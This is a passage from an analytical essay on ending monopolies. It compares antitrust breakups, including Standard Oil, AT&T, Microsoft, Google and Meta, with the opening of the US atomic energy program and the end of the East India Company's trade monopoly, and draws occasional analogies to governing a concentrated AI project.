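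Her questions at trial had suggested the same view. Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup* reports that she doubted whether there was a credible buyer, because an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She also expected Google to get a sale postponed during its appeal, possibly for years. Conduct rules could take effect within a year, even during an appeal. Slow appeals therefore give a judge a practical reason to choose the weaker remedy.

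Under the judge's rules, Google must stop requiring publishers to use the two products together, give competing ad servers the same access to AdX bids as its own, and let publishers set different minimum prices on different exchanges. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that the pricing change alone would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent. A monitor will have access to Google's employees and source code. The rules last six years, though the government wanted fifteen, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

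Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the search and advertising rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. It is too early to know whether that is right, but Google keeps both the exchange and a financial reason to favor it, the kind of motive Baxter had wanted to remove from the Bell System. The monitor will have to detect any favoritism inside auctions that finish in a fraction of a second. Google has said it will appeal. The two sides were still working through the text of the final judgment in mid-November, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

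### Meta's changing market

Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and regulators allowed both purchases. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo them. It said Meta had kept a monopoly in personal social networking by buying the companies most likely to threaten it. It quoted an email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

Usman had expected these businesses to be much easier to separate than anything a company had developed internally, because each could survive alone. The FTC never got to separate them, because in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly. By the trial that spring, Meta's users were spending much of their time on short videos, so he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors.

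The FTC appealed in January 2026 (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). It argues that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, rather than when the case reached trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Under Boasberg's approach, defendants in fast-moving markets gain from delay. But the FTC's approach could lead a court to break up a company that had already lost its power to exclude rivals.

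Meta responds that posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Meta decides what goes into those feeds, so the numbers partly reflect its own choices. TikTok's growth is better evidence of competition because Meta did not control it. The D.C. Circuit will also hear the FTC's appeal in January 2027.

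### How long the cases took

| Case | Breakup sought | Result | Time from suit to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1906 | Separation of the holding company's subsidiaries | Supreme Court upheld it, 1911 | 4½ years |
| United Shoe, 1947 | Three companies, later two | Partial divestiture agreed, 1969 | 22 years |
| IBM, 1969 | Several companies | Government dropped the case, 1982 | 13 years |
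| AT&T, 1974 | Separation of Western Electric and other parts | Local companies separated, 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft, 1998 | Two companies | Conduct settlement, 2001 | 3½ years |
| Google search, 2020 | Sale of Chrome, possibly Android | Conduct remedy, 2025 (on appeal) | 5 years |
| Meta, 2020 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Judgment for Meta, 2025 (on appeal) | 5 years |
| Google advertising, 2023 | Sale of AdX, possibly the ad server | Conduct remedy, 2026 (not yet final in November) | Over 3½ years |

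Even the fast cases took more than three years, and hurrying can jeopardize a breakup. Judge Jackson put Microsoft's trial on an accelerated schedule and skipped the hearing on remedies, and an appeals court overturned his breakup order as a result.

But long cases don't always fail. AT&T's breakup took nine years, but in 1984 its competitors still could not reach most customers without its local lines, so the government's theory fit the industry as well as it had at the start. IBM's and Meta's markets changed much more while their cases were pending. Judges who expect such changes may also hesitate to order a breakup, as Mehta did with generative AI.

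Changes of administration are a less consistent obstacle. New officials dropped the IBM case and gave up on breaking up Microsoft, but the search and Meta suits began in Donald Trump's first term, continued under Joe Biden, and were still going in Trump's second. The Justice Department still sought the sale of AdX after control of the White House had changed during the case. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes enforcement agencies as more willing to settle, and the department's antitrust chief left in February 2026. But the government kept asking for a breakup in both Google cases, and the judges refused.

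## What happened to monopolies that belonged to a state or had armed force?

Google and Microsoft could fight a breakup only in court, because they had no armed force and were not part of the government suing them. The American atomic energy program was in a stronger position because it belonged to the state, and the English East India Company was because it had an army. A consolidated AI project run by a government would start out as part of the state, as the atomic energy program did.

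When a monopoly belongs to a state or has armed force, it matters whether ending it disperses its power or only transfers it. Power is dispersed when several organizations hold it and each can use it without the others' permission. It is transferred when one new owner gets all of it, as when a state sells a public monopoly whole to private investors or nationalizes a private one. A transfer can still be an improvement if the new owner answers to voters or judges and the old one did not, but anyone who later captures the new owner gets all the power at once.

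### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The US Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A year after the war, Congress handed the technology to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The AEC also owned every plant that produced this material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It could build weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

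The monopoly also covered information. Data about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power was secret unless the AEC cleared it for publication, and a person who disclosed it intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. The FBI had to investigate people before they could work for the AEC or see its secrets. A would-be competitor therefore could not own the plant or the fuel, or legally learn much of what it needed to know.

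However, the AEC could pay contractors to run its plants. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide operated enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Private companies therefore had staff who knew the technology well before they could own any of it, which probably made it easier to open the industry to them later.

Congress also planned for civilian competition. Whenever the AEC thought a civilian use had become practical, it had to report this to the president, who would pass the report to Congress with his recommendations. The AEC could begin issuing licenses once Congress had then been in session for ninety days. The licenses could not be exclusive, and the AEC had to refuse or restrict any that might foster a private monopoly.

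This plan had two weaknesses. The AEC itself decided when a civilian use was practical, so it controlled the first step toward ending its own monopoly. With narrow exceptions, the plan also barred licenses for any activity that produced new fissionable material. Uranium reactors make plutonium as they run, so this rule excluded ordinary private power stations until Congress changed the law.

Foreign governments broke the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and passed on its secrets. Britain tested its own in 1952, after Congress had cut it off from American atomic information. More countries now had the bomb, but in each one the state still controlled every weapon.

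### Private reactors in 1954

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the pressure for civilian atomic power mainly to officials. Forecasts showed no urgent need for new power stations, but Britain was making progress with reactors, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned of a "nuclear power race" that could draw countries short of energy toward Moscow. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to show that atomic technology had peaceful uses, and made this case to the United Nations that December.

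At hearings in 1953, company spokesmen told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, that they could make progress only if the government relaxed its secrecy rules. Some electric utilities wanted experience with the technology, and companies that made reactor parts hoped to sell them abroad.

In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build and own reactors under license and ended the government's monopoly on technical data. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies.

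Few utilities hurried to take part. Nuclear plants were certain to cost more than coal or oil plants, and a General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that accidents were possible no matter how careful everyone was. In January 1955 the government, which had been the only legal owner of such plants, offered companies incentives to build them. The AEC would do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidize some of their own research and waive fuel charges for seven years. By that August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, two of them without government help.

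Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, each with a different design. Their bill narrowly failed. If it had passed, private reactors would have remained legal, but the government would have become the main builder in an industry it had just opened to private companies.

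### Private fuel, and the end of the AEC

The 1954 act required the AEC to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that a single agency could not do all of this well, and that the AEC put weapons and promotion ahead of safety regulation. In 1956, for example, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor near Lake Erie. The AEC granted a construction permit despite its safety advisers' reservations. William Baxter later worried about a similar conflict of interest at AT&T.

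Congress ended mandatory state ownership of reactor fuel in 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" but promised that the government would keep the necessary control over nuclear material. Utilities could now buy their fuel, but they still needed a license to possess it.

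By the early 1970s, critics of nuclear power were attacking the AEC for regulating an industry it was supposed to promote. President Richard Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research, and the 1973 oil embargo made that more urgent. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC's research programs, weapons plants and laboratories went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, and then in 1977 to the new Department of Energy.

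The split dispersed some power within the government, because the officials who promoted reactors no longer decided whether they were safe, but it only transferred authority over weapons. The civilian side of the program had changed a great deal by then, but Wellerstein (2018), in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, notes that the 1954 act had left the rules on making and holding weapons largely unchanged.

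### The sale of uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to more than 90 percent for weapons. After 1974 the federal government still enriched uranium itself, at plants in Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee.

The pressure to sell the enrichment business came mostly from its finances. GAO's *The Future of DOE's Uranium Enrichment Program* (1988) describes aging plants, billions of dollars in unrecovered costs and huge payments for electricity the program was not using. Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* traces the sale to a twenty-year effort to make enrichment more "business-like". In 1992 Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to take over enrichment.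 A second law in 1996 set terms for selling the company, and in July 1998 the Treasury sold all of USEC's shares to the public for about $1.9 billion, roughly $800 million more than expected, according to GAO.

USEC was privatized whole, so the United States still had only one uranium enricher. The company had foreign competitors. It leased its plants from the Department of Energy and could not sell itself freely to foreigners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) approved the transfer of USEC's operating certificates after concluding that the private company would meet federal rules, including limits on foreign involvement.

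USEC also bought reactor fuel from Russia on the government's behalf, under a 1993 agreement that Russia would make the fuel by diluting 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. In 1999 USEC considered resigning from this role unless the government paid it $200 million, because falling prices had reduced its profit. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports that USEC decided to stay without the money, and that the government committee overseeing the deal had no procedure for replacing it. USEC described staying profitable as its priority. In June 2000 it announced that it would close one of its two plants, and the Department of Energy then set aside $630 million, partly to keep that plant ready to restart.

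The U.S. government had given up ownership of USEC, a uranium enrichment monopoly that it still needed. In 2014 USEC was the only company enriching uranium with American technology, and the Department of Energy said international agreements required it to use that technology for weapons needs. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) reports that the department had transferred uranium to USEC to support a new generation of enrichment technology. USEC filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2014 and emerged in September as Centrus Energy.

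### Why the weapons stayed

American officials opened civilian atomic power because they expected it to help the state. They expected it to bring prestige abroad, help counter Soviet competition and, by opening enrichment, relieve the government of an expensive business. Private companies asked for data and fuel because they wanted to sell electricity and equipment. They had no comparable reason to seek their own bombs, which they could legally sell only to the government.

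The government could also separate civilian from military uses, at least roughly. Reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and the 1946 act had already barred the AEC from giving an applicant enough fissionable material for one, so the government could license reactors without giving their owners a weapon. The separation is imperfect because enrichment plants can raise uranium to weapons grade and reactors make plutonium, so the state had to keep inspecting and licensing the industry it had opened. Civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model may be harder to separate, because a hospital or an army could use the same weights.

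Congress could impose all these changes on the AEC because it had created and funded the agency and could abolish it. No court or private company could have forced Congress and the president to share control of the weapons if both had refused. The atomic case is therefore good evidence that a state can open a technology it owns, but it gives little reason to expect a state to give up the part of that technology that makes the state powerful.

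### A company with an army

The East India Company lost its trading monopoly while it still commanded an army. Queen Elizabeth I had chartered it in 1600 with the exclusive English right to trade with Asia. Bogart (2016), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, explains that this right was insecure until the middle of the eighteenth century. Monarchs and Parliament let competitors in and made the Company lend them money to keep its privileges.

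The Company began to turn into a government at about the same time. Its troops won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect land revenue there. *The Making of the 'Free Trade Nation'* (Kumagai, 2018) describes how its military and administrative costs then soared. The directors in London could not stop their officers in India from conquering more territory, and the Company was always short of capital. It had to pay dividends and interest in Britain, and raised much of the money by selling Indian cloth and Chinese tea there.

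Conquest therefore left the Company dependent on London. Its army could collect taxes in Bengal but was of little use against Parliament, which had authority over the directors, the shareholders and the market where the Company sold its goods.

Parliament also extended the East India Company's charter for twenty years at a time, as UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* explains, so the Company's privileges would lapse unless Parliament renewed them. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, by contrast, American control would have continued if the talks had failed. An expiry date could make an AI project's privileges depend on renewal, as the Company's did.

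But the 1793 renewal left most of the monopoly in place. Cotton manufacturers in Glasgow and Manchester were using new machines and wanted to keep cheap Indian cloth out of Britain. The Glasgow group also wanted to trade with Asia in its own ships. Woollen manufacturers in Exeter and Norwich already sold goods through the Company and asked only for modest changes. Ministers gave private merchants somewhat better access but rejected many of the manufacturers' other demands. Kumagai blames the manufacturers' failure largely on the lack of a shared national strategy.

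When the next renewal came in 1813, the campaigners had a nationwide network and mainly wanted to sell their own goods in India. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but let it keep the China trade. Kumagai gives much of the credit to the network. Bogart also points to the declining value of the Company's customs payments and the assassination of Prime Minister Spencer Perceval in 1812, which weakened the Company's political connections. CAPASIA, a research project on European trading posts in Asia, cites the historian Anthony Webster's view that ministers wanted to strengthen the economy during the war with Napoleon. These explanations are compatible, because the campaigners demanded the change while the war and the Company's weaker position gave ministers less reason to resist it.

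Private merchants were ready to use the opening. British trading firms called agency houses already operated within Asia, partly with money the Company's own employees had invested. By 1813 some provincial manufacturers had business ties with merchants there. As with satellites in the 1980s, competitors existed before the government gave them full access.

In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's China monopoly and barred the Company from trading at all. Eyles's *Abolition of the East India Company's monopoly, 1833* attributes this mainly to pressure from industrial towns and from ports outside London, whose campaigners were numerous and loud but never really understood the trade in China.

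Opening the trade dispersed it among many merchants but did nothing to reduce the power that the Company or the British state had over Indians. The Company still governed much of India. Madras and Bombay kept their own armies under the 1833 act, according to The Victorian Web, and the Company went on acquiring territory until 1856. Meanwhile, Parliament declared in 1813 that the Crown was sovereign over all the Company's lands, and in 1833 it gave the Board of Control, which supervised the Company for the government, full authority over the Company.

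### The rebellion of 1857

The Company's own soldiers did more to end its rule than any competitor. Most of its troops were Indians, known as sepoys. In 1857 many of them revolted after hearing that new rifle cartridges, which they had to bite open, were greased with animal fat that their religions forbade them to touch. Wider anger at the Company's oppressive rule helped the revolt spread. The Company regained control with great brutality, but the British government no longer trusted it to govern.

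The East India Company's 1853 charter had no fixed term, so Parliament had no renewal date to wait for. In 1858 it transferred the Company's territory and armed forces to the Crown. A minister in London, the Secretary of State for India, took over from the Company's directors, and the Crown appointed the governor-general. The Company then existed only as a legal entity until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

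The sepoy rebellion is much stronger evidence than the Standard Oil or AT&T case that the people a monopolist depends on can bring it down. The Company could not hold India without sepoys, and it nearly lost the country once enough of them refused to obey. But the rebels did not choose what replaced it. Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the state, and Indians gained little say over their use.

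The Company's European soldiers resisted the transfer, objecting that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to serve the Crown or offered them a new enlistment bounty. The government eventually let them leave, and about 10,000 did, but their resistance did not preserve the Company's army.

### Breakups by occupying armies

Occupying armies broke up some of the largest industrial combinations in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. The owners could not turn to their own governments for protection because the Allies had defeated those governments. IG Farben, formed in 1925, dominated the German chemical industry and had used forced labor at Auschwitz. The Allies seized it in 1945, and by the early 1950s the Western powers had divided most of its West German business among BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, three of the firms that had merged to create it. The Soviet authorities took over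 the plants in their zone, putting them under state control. Hoechst later absorbed Cassella, a smaller successor, but the three main companies never merged with one another again.

In Japan the American-led occupation dissolved the holding companies of the zaibatsu, family-controlled groups such as Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo that owned banks, factories and trading houses. It also took the families' shares and had them sold, a step the American courts had not taken with Standard Oil's owners. A 1947 law was meant to split up large operating companies too. The authorities initially considered 325 companies but broke up fewer than twenty, because the US government had decided it needed a strong Japanese economy in the Cold War. Many of the separated businesses later recombined. Mitsubishi's trading company came back together in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959, and the three parts of Mitsubishi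 Heavy Industries merged in 1964. Companies from the old groups also bought shares in one another and formed new groups around their former banks, though the founding families never regained control.

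## Which conditions made the successful cases possible?

The American authorities in occupied Japan could order almost any breakup they wanted, but many of the companies they separated later merged again. Winning a decision against a monopolist, carrying it out and making it last are different tasks, and a condition that helps with one may not help with the others.

Seven conditions recur across the cases. The table compares fourteen episodes against them, treating Ohio's 1892 case against Standard Oil separately from the federal one. "Untested" means that a case ended before the condition could matter.

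| Case | Outcome | Authority able to compel | Rivals or customers wanted entry | Separable parts | Owners kept most wealth | Outsiders could learn what it did | Managers and staff carried it out | Market already changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, Ohio, 1892 | Failed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Little |
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Broken up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
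| AT&T, 1984 | Broken up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Intelsat, 1984–2001 | Opened, then privatized | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alcoa, 1945–48 | State equipped two rivals | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Little needed | Yes |
| Civilian atomic power, 1954–64 | Opened | Yes | Partly | Partly | State-owned | Partly | Yes | No |
| East India Company's trade, 1813–33 | Opened | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Unclear | Partly | Little needed | Yes |
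| Japanese zaibatsu, from 1945 | Broken up, partly re-formed | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| United Shoe, 1947–69 | Partial breakup after 22 years | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| IBM, 1969–82 | Case dropped | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| Microsoft, 1998–2001 | Conduct rules | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Untested | Yes | Slowly | Partly |
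| Meta, 2020–25 | Government lost, on appeal | Yes | Yes | Probably | Untested | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| Google search, 2020–25 | Conduct rules, on appeal | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | Too early | Yes |
| Google advertising, 2023–26 | Conduct rules | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Untested | Yes | Too early | Unclear |

Some entries are rough judgments, but the columns on legal power and rivals clearly do little to distinguish the successes from the failures. American courts had the legal power to break up IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and all four companies had rivals that wanted more room to compete, so those conditions may be necessary but weren't enough. The column on managers and staff has few firm entries among the failures, because when a judge refuses a breakup, employees never have to carry it out.

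### Winning the decision

Standard Oil best shows why opponents of a monopoly need an authority that can compel it, because they tried to break it up both with and without one. The company had many of the same owners and much the same structure in 1892 and 1911, but only the federal court in 1911 had authority over all of it.

A monopoly can end without compulsion. Nobody ordered Intelsat to privatize, though Congress put commercial pressure on it. The Soviet atomic bomb is a stronger example, because it ended the American monopoly even though nobody could give orders to the US government. But that route requires a rival that can build the technology where the monopolist can't stop it.

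Officials also have to be willing to use their power. The Defense Department's objections protected AT&T in the 1950s, but William Baxter pursued the case in the 1980s despite similar objections.

Outsiders' knowledge of a company helps because officials and judges can act only on what they know. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on Standard Oil, a rival refiner, a journalist and a federal bureau had exposed much of how the company worked. Other campaigns succeeded with much less knowledge. The opponents of the East India Company's China monopoly never really understood the trade they wanted to open, but they were asking Parliament to remove a legal privilege, which takes less inside knowledge than dividing a business. Congress opened civilian atomic power while much of the technical data was still secret, and it could release the data in the same law.

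A changing market can help or hurt an effort to undo a monopoly, depending on who decides. It weakened the government's court cases against IBM and Meta, and it made Judge Mehta reluctant to break up Google. But cheaper satellites helped persuade the Reagan administration to allow competitors to Intelsat. A court usually has to decide whether a company has monopoly power and whether illegal conduct produced it, and change makes both harder to prove. A president or legislature can just decide whether an old privilege is still worth keeping.

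### Carrying it out

Breaking up a company requires knowing where to divide it. The economists Kwoka and Valletti, in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy*, recommend looking for "fault lines", such as the boundary around a business it once bought. Standard Oil's subsidiaries provided unusually clear fault lines.

A breakup is still possible without such clear lines. United Shoe had only one factory, and it gave up machine models rather than part of the plant. American Tobacco, which made 86 percent of American cigarettes in 1910, bought leaf centrally for its different businesses. The Supreme Court ordered its dissolution in 1911, and according to Kwoka and Valletti the breakup took only eight months.

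A company that expects a breakup can try to make itself harder to split by combining its operations. Kwoka and Valletti mention a suspicion that General Motors combined the assembly operations of its five car divisions partly for this reason. Other companies have parts that are easy to identify but can't support themselves financially. Usman points out that many online services are free to users because advertisers pay for them. If a court put the service and the advertising business into separate companies, the service might have to start charging.

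Owners have less reason to fight a breakup if they keep most of their wealth. AT&T's owners kept most of theirs, and Standard Oil's investors seem to have expected little harm. Crandall finds that, after adjusting for market movements, Standard Oil's shares underperformed by about 11 percent in the month the government sued, but by only 2 percent in the month of the Supreme Court's decision.

The Paramount case is evidence that owners can lose more and still fail to stop a breakup. In the six months after the Supreme Court ruled in 1948, shares in the seven film companies that Crandall tracked did 14 to 40 percent worse than market movements would explain. The five that owned large theater chains still had to give up those chains. The families behind the zaibatsu lost their shares entirely, but that required a military occupation.

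One drawback of letting owners keep their shares is that the successor companies can end up with the same major owners. This happened with Standard Oil and with American Tobacco, whose largest shareholders held important positions in all three main successors. When objectors raised this in the American Tobacco case, the judges replied that they were a court of law, not a commerce commission.

AT&T's breakup depended most on the company's own staff. In two years they had to reallocate 70 million customer accounts, 200 million customer records, 24,000 buildings and 177,000 vehicles, according to an insider's account that Kwoka and Valletti cite. Outsiders could hardly have done this in the same time. But some monopolies end without much help from insiders. The US government ended Alcoa's aluminum monopoly mainly by selling wartime plants to two competitors. It also induced Alcoa to let them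 use its alumina patents for free, but it didn't need Alcoa's employees to divide anything.

### Making it last

Once a monopoly is opened to competition, other companies have to enter the market. MCI was so eager that it began selling ordinary long-distance calls in 1974 without the FCC's permission. The FCC tried to stop it, but the federal courts sided with MCI. After the breakup gave MCI and others better access to local lines, AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90 percent in 1984 to 67.5 percent in 1989 and 44.5 percent in 1997, according to figures that Crandall reproduces.

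A market can be opened without eager rivals, but opening it then achieves less. Few electric utilities hurried to build reactors after 1954, so the government had to offer them incentives. The board that sold the wartime aluminum plants approached more than 200 metals companies, but only Reynolds and Kaiser would pay for enough of the production chain to compete with Alcoa on equal terms. Major new film distributors did not appear until nearly twenty years after the Paramount decision.

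A changing market helps most at this stage, because newcomers can compete for customers the monopolist hasn't yet secured. Between 1899 and the years just before the breakup, Standard Oil's share of the kerosene market fell only from 85 to 75 percent, while its share of the newer and faster-growing fuel oil market fell from 85 to 31 percent. AT&T's breakup shows that a market can become competitive even when the monopolist's main source of power, in this case the local telephone monopoly, survives under other owners.

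Legal bans on recombination worked poorly in both the Standard Oil and Intelsat cases. In oil, telephones and satellites, companies that had never belonged to the monopoly did more than legal restrictions to stop it from coming back.

### Whose refusal could have stopped a breakup?

Every breakup needed help from many people, but some could have blocked it much more easily than others.

- Judges could stop a breakup outright, and several did. Judge Wyzanski's refusal in 1953 kept United Shoe together for another sixteen years.
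- Officials could decline to sue or could drop a case, as they did with IBM.
- Executives could delay or evade an order, as the Standard Oil trustees did in Ohio. If AT&T's chairman had refused to settle, the court might still have ordered a smaller breakup.
- Engineers had to separate networks and machines. No case here failed because they refused.
- Clerks had to transfer shares, accounts and records. None of these cases turned on their refusal either.
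- Investors had to exchange their shares or buy the separated businesses. Standard's investors helped the trustees keep control in the 1890s by holding on to their certificates, while Intelsat found private buyers after it withdrew its public share sale.

The Microsoft case comes closest to showing that a company can defeat a remedy by failing to do the work it requires. Under its conduct settlement, Microsoft had three years to write technical documents explaining how its servers communicated with desktop computers, so that competitors could connect to them. As the deadline approached, Kwoka and Valletti report, Microsoft said it needed two more years because it was having trouble hiring competent employees. Justice Department lawyers and outside companies complained that it was stalling. The department later allowed a further two-year extension, which also expired. The government accepted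 the work as "substantially complete" nine and a half years after the original order, with hundreds of technical issues unresolved.

Microsoft's managers had little reason to want the documents finished, and outsiders didn't know enough to write them, though nobody has shown that the company's engineers refused to do so. A breakup could face the same problem if managers opposed it and only their staff understood how to separate the business.

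The sepoys were the only ordinary employees in these cases who forced an owner to give up control. Their revolt ended the East India Company's rule, but they were soldiers refusing to hold a country for their employer. Standard Oil's clerks and AT&T's engineers carried out breakups that judges and executives had already decided on. These cases give some support to the idea that a monopoly's staff are needed to dismantle it, and much less to the idea that they can force its owners to give up control.

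But the fact that engineers and clerks didn't refuse to cooperate doesn't prove that they had no power. AT&T's employees mostly kept their jobs, and their managers had told them to cooperate. Nobody knows what would have happened if thousands of switching engineers had walked out in 1983. The government could have hired replacements for some of them, but it had only two years, and few outsiders understood the network.

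### Do breakups work?

Economists and lawyers disagree about which breakups succeeded partly because they use different standards. Crandall judges a breakup by whether it lowered prices and raised output. He examined nine prominent cases and found benefits he could credit in only one, the AT&T breakup.

For Standard Oil, he modeled American crude oil production and prices from 1889 to 1917, allowing for national income, electricity production and the growth trends before and after the western oil discoveries. He then tested whether the years after the 1911 breakup looked different. Prices did not change significantly. Production was slightly lower than the model predicted, but the difference was only marginally significant. The test covers six years after the breakup, several of them during the First World War, and he lacked the annual data to repeat it for gasoline and kerosene. It is therefore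 better evidence that the breakup had no large effect on crude oil than that it had no effect on the industry.

Whether the breakup of American Tobacco succeeded depends on the standard used to judge it. The court gave about 37 percent of national cigarette production to the new American Tobacco, 28 percent to Liggett & Myers and 15 percent to P. Lorillard. These companies competed mainly through advertising. Real cigarette prices did not clearly fall, and profits over the following decades were about as high as the trust's had been. Crandall reasonably concludes that consumers gained little. Someone worried about concentrated control could still call the breakup a partial success, because a single company no longer controlled the industry and Reynolds, with its new Camel brand, soon became the price leader.

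The Paramount case is harder to defend by any standard. The government separated the largest film distributors from their theaters partly so that new distributors could get their films shown. The breakup seems to have failed to bring in these rivals. The seven surviving defendants had 76 percent of film rental revenue in 1948 and still had at least 70 percent in 1966–67. Ticket prices rose by 36 percent in the first decade, while consumer prices overall rose by 20 percent, but television was taking away the audience at the same time, so the breakup may not have caused the price increases.

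Kwoka and Valletti instead judge a breakup by whether it is feasible, whether the separated companies survive, and whether competition ends up stronger than under the realistic alternatives. They say they know of no breakup that a government attempted and found impossible, and no obvious case in which a completed breakup harmed competition.

Kwoka and Valletti's smaller cases support the claim that a government can undo a merger years later. Magnesium Elektron bought its only competitor in magnesium plates for photoengraving in 2007. The FTC challenged the purchase more than five years later and made the company hand over the technology, customer lists and manuals that another supplier needed. Both companies were still in business when Kwoka and Valletti wrote. In Britain, a 2009 investigation led the owner of seven airports to sell three of them, and the competition authority later found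 lower operating costs and better service.

They also point out that companies often divide themselves. A survey of 86 of the 100 largest American companies counted 2,307 mergers and acquisitions and 1,611 divestitures in the 1990s. A consulting firm's study of about forty large divestitures found that they typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1 percent of revenue.

One weakness of this evidence is that managers choose which business to sell, so they can pick one that is easy to separate, and they want the sale to succeed. Courts also tend to refuse the most difficult breakups, as one did with United Shoe in 1953, so a good record among attempted breakups is little evidence that the ones judges thought too risky would have worked. The claim that no breakup harmed competition is at best disputed, because Crandall thinks the Paramount decrees may have raised costs without bringing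 in competitors.

*In Defense of Breakups* (2020), by the law professor Van Loo, is mostly about whether governments can administer a breakup competently. He thinks the doubts rest on outdated anecdotes, including some about Standard Oil and AT&T, and recommends giving businesses a larger part in designing and carrying out the separation. Usman quotes Van Loo's summary of the opposing view, that courts might destroy what attracts customers to a company because they can't easily identify it.

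The AT&T breakup supports Van Loo's recommendation, since Baxter left the planning to the company's managers and they finished on time. But they had already agreed to the breakup. A company that is still fighting its breakup could use a larger role in the planning to delay it, as Microsoft did with its documents.

Both sides in this debate are unhappy with conduct rules. *Scrambled Eggs* describes companies repeatedly finding ways around them. *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, which Crandall co-wrote, examined ten prominent conduct remedies and found that some had no effect except to cost money and others probably left consumers worse off. But Crandall tends to trust new competitors and changing markets, while Kwoka and Valletti think that a failed conduct rule strengthens the case for a breakup.

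Crandall's work for Microsoft linked this debate to current cases, and so did the Open Markets Institute when it promoted Kwoka and Valletti's paper in its *New Report* a week after the FTC sued Facebook.

Crandall's best evidence that equal access would have made the AT&T breakup unnecessary comes from comparing three countries. Britain opened long-distance service to a competitor in the mid-1980s without breaking up British Telecom (BT) or requiring equal access, and BT still had about 73 percent of the market in 1998. Canada opened its market in 1992, also without a breakup, but required equal access. By mid-1999 the established companies' share there had fallen to 65 percent. Competitors in Canada had won a larger share in seven years than BT's competitors had in about twice that time.

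This comparison makes it likely that equal access caused much of the American result. It doesn't show that the FCC could have achieved the same result in the 1970s. Canada acted after American telephone companies had converted most of their lines, so the equipment it needed already existed. Britain also let in only one competitor at first.

Later British experience suggests that a simple access rule may not be enough when the monopolist wants to resist it. Kwoka and Valletti describe how the regulator Ofcom first made BT share its network with other broadband companies, with disappointing results. When Ofcom considered breaking BT up in 2005, BT avoided this by making 236 legally enforceable commitments, including putting its local network into a division with its own board. Competitors then invested more in their own equipment. The threat of a breakup helped make the access rules work.

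American electricity regulators went further. They first required utilities to carry independent producers' electricity on equal terms, then required published prices, and most states eventually made utilities sell their power plants. At each step, regulators had trouble telling whether a utility was favoring its own electricity. AT&T's competitors had complained of much the same problem.

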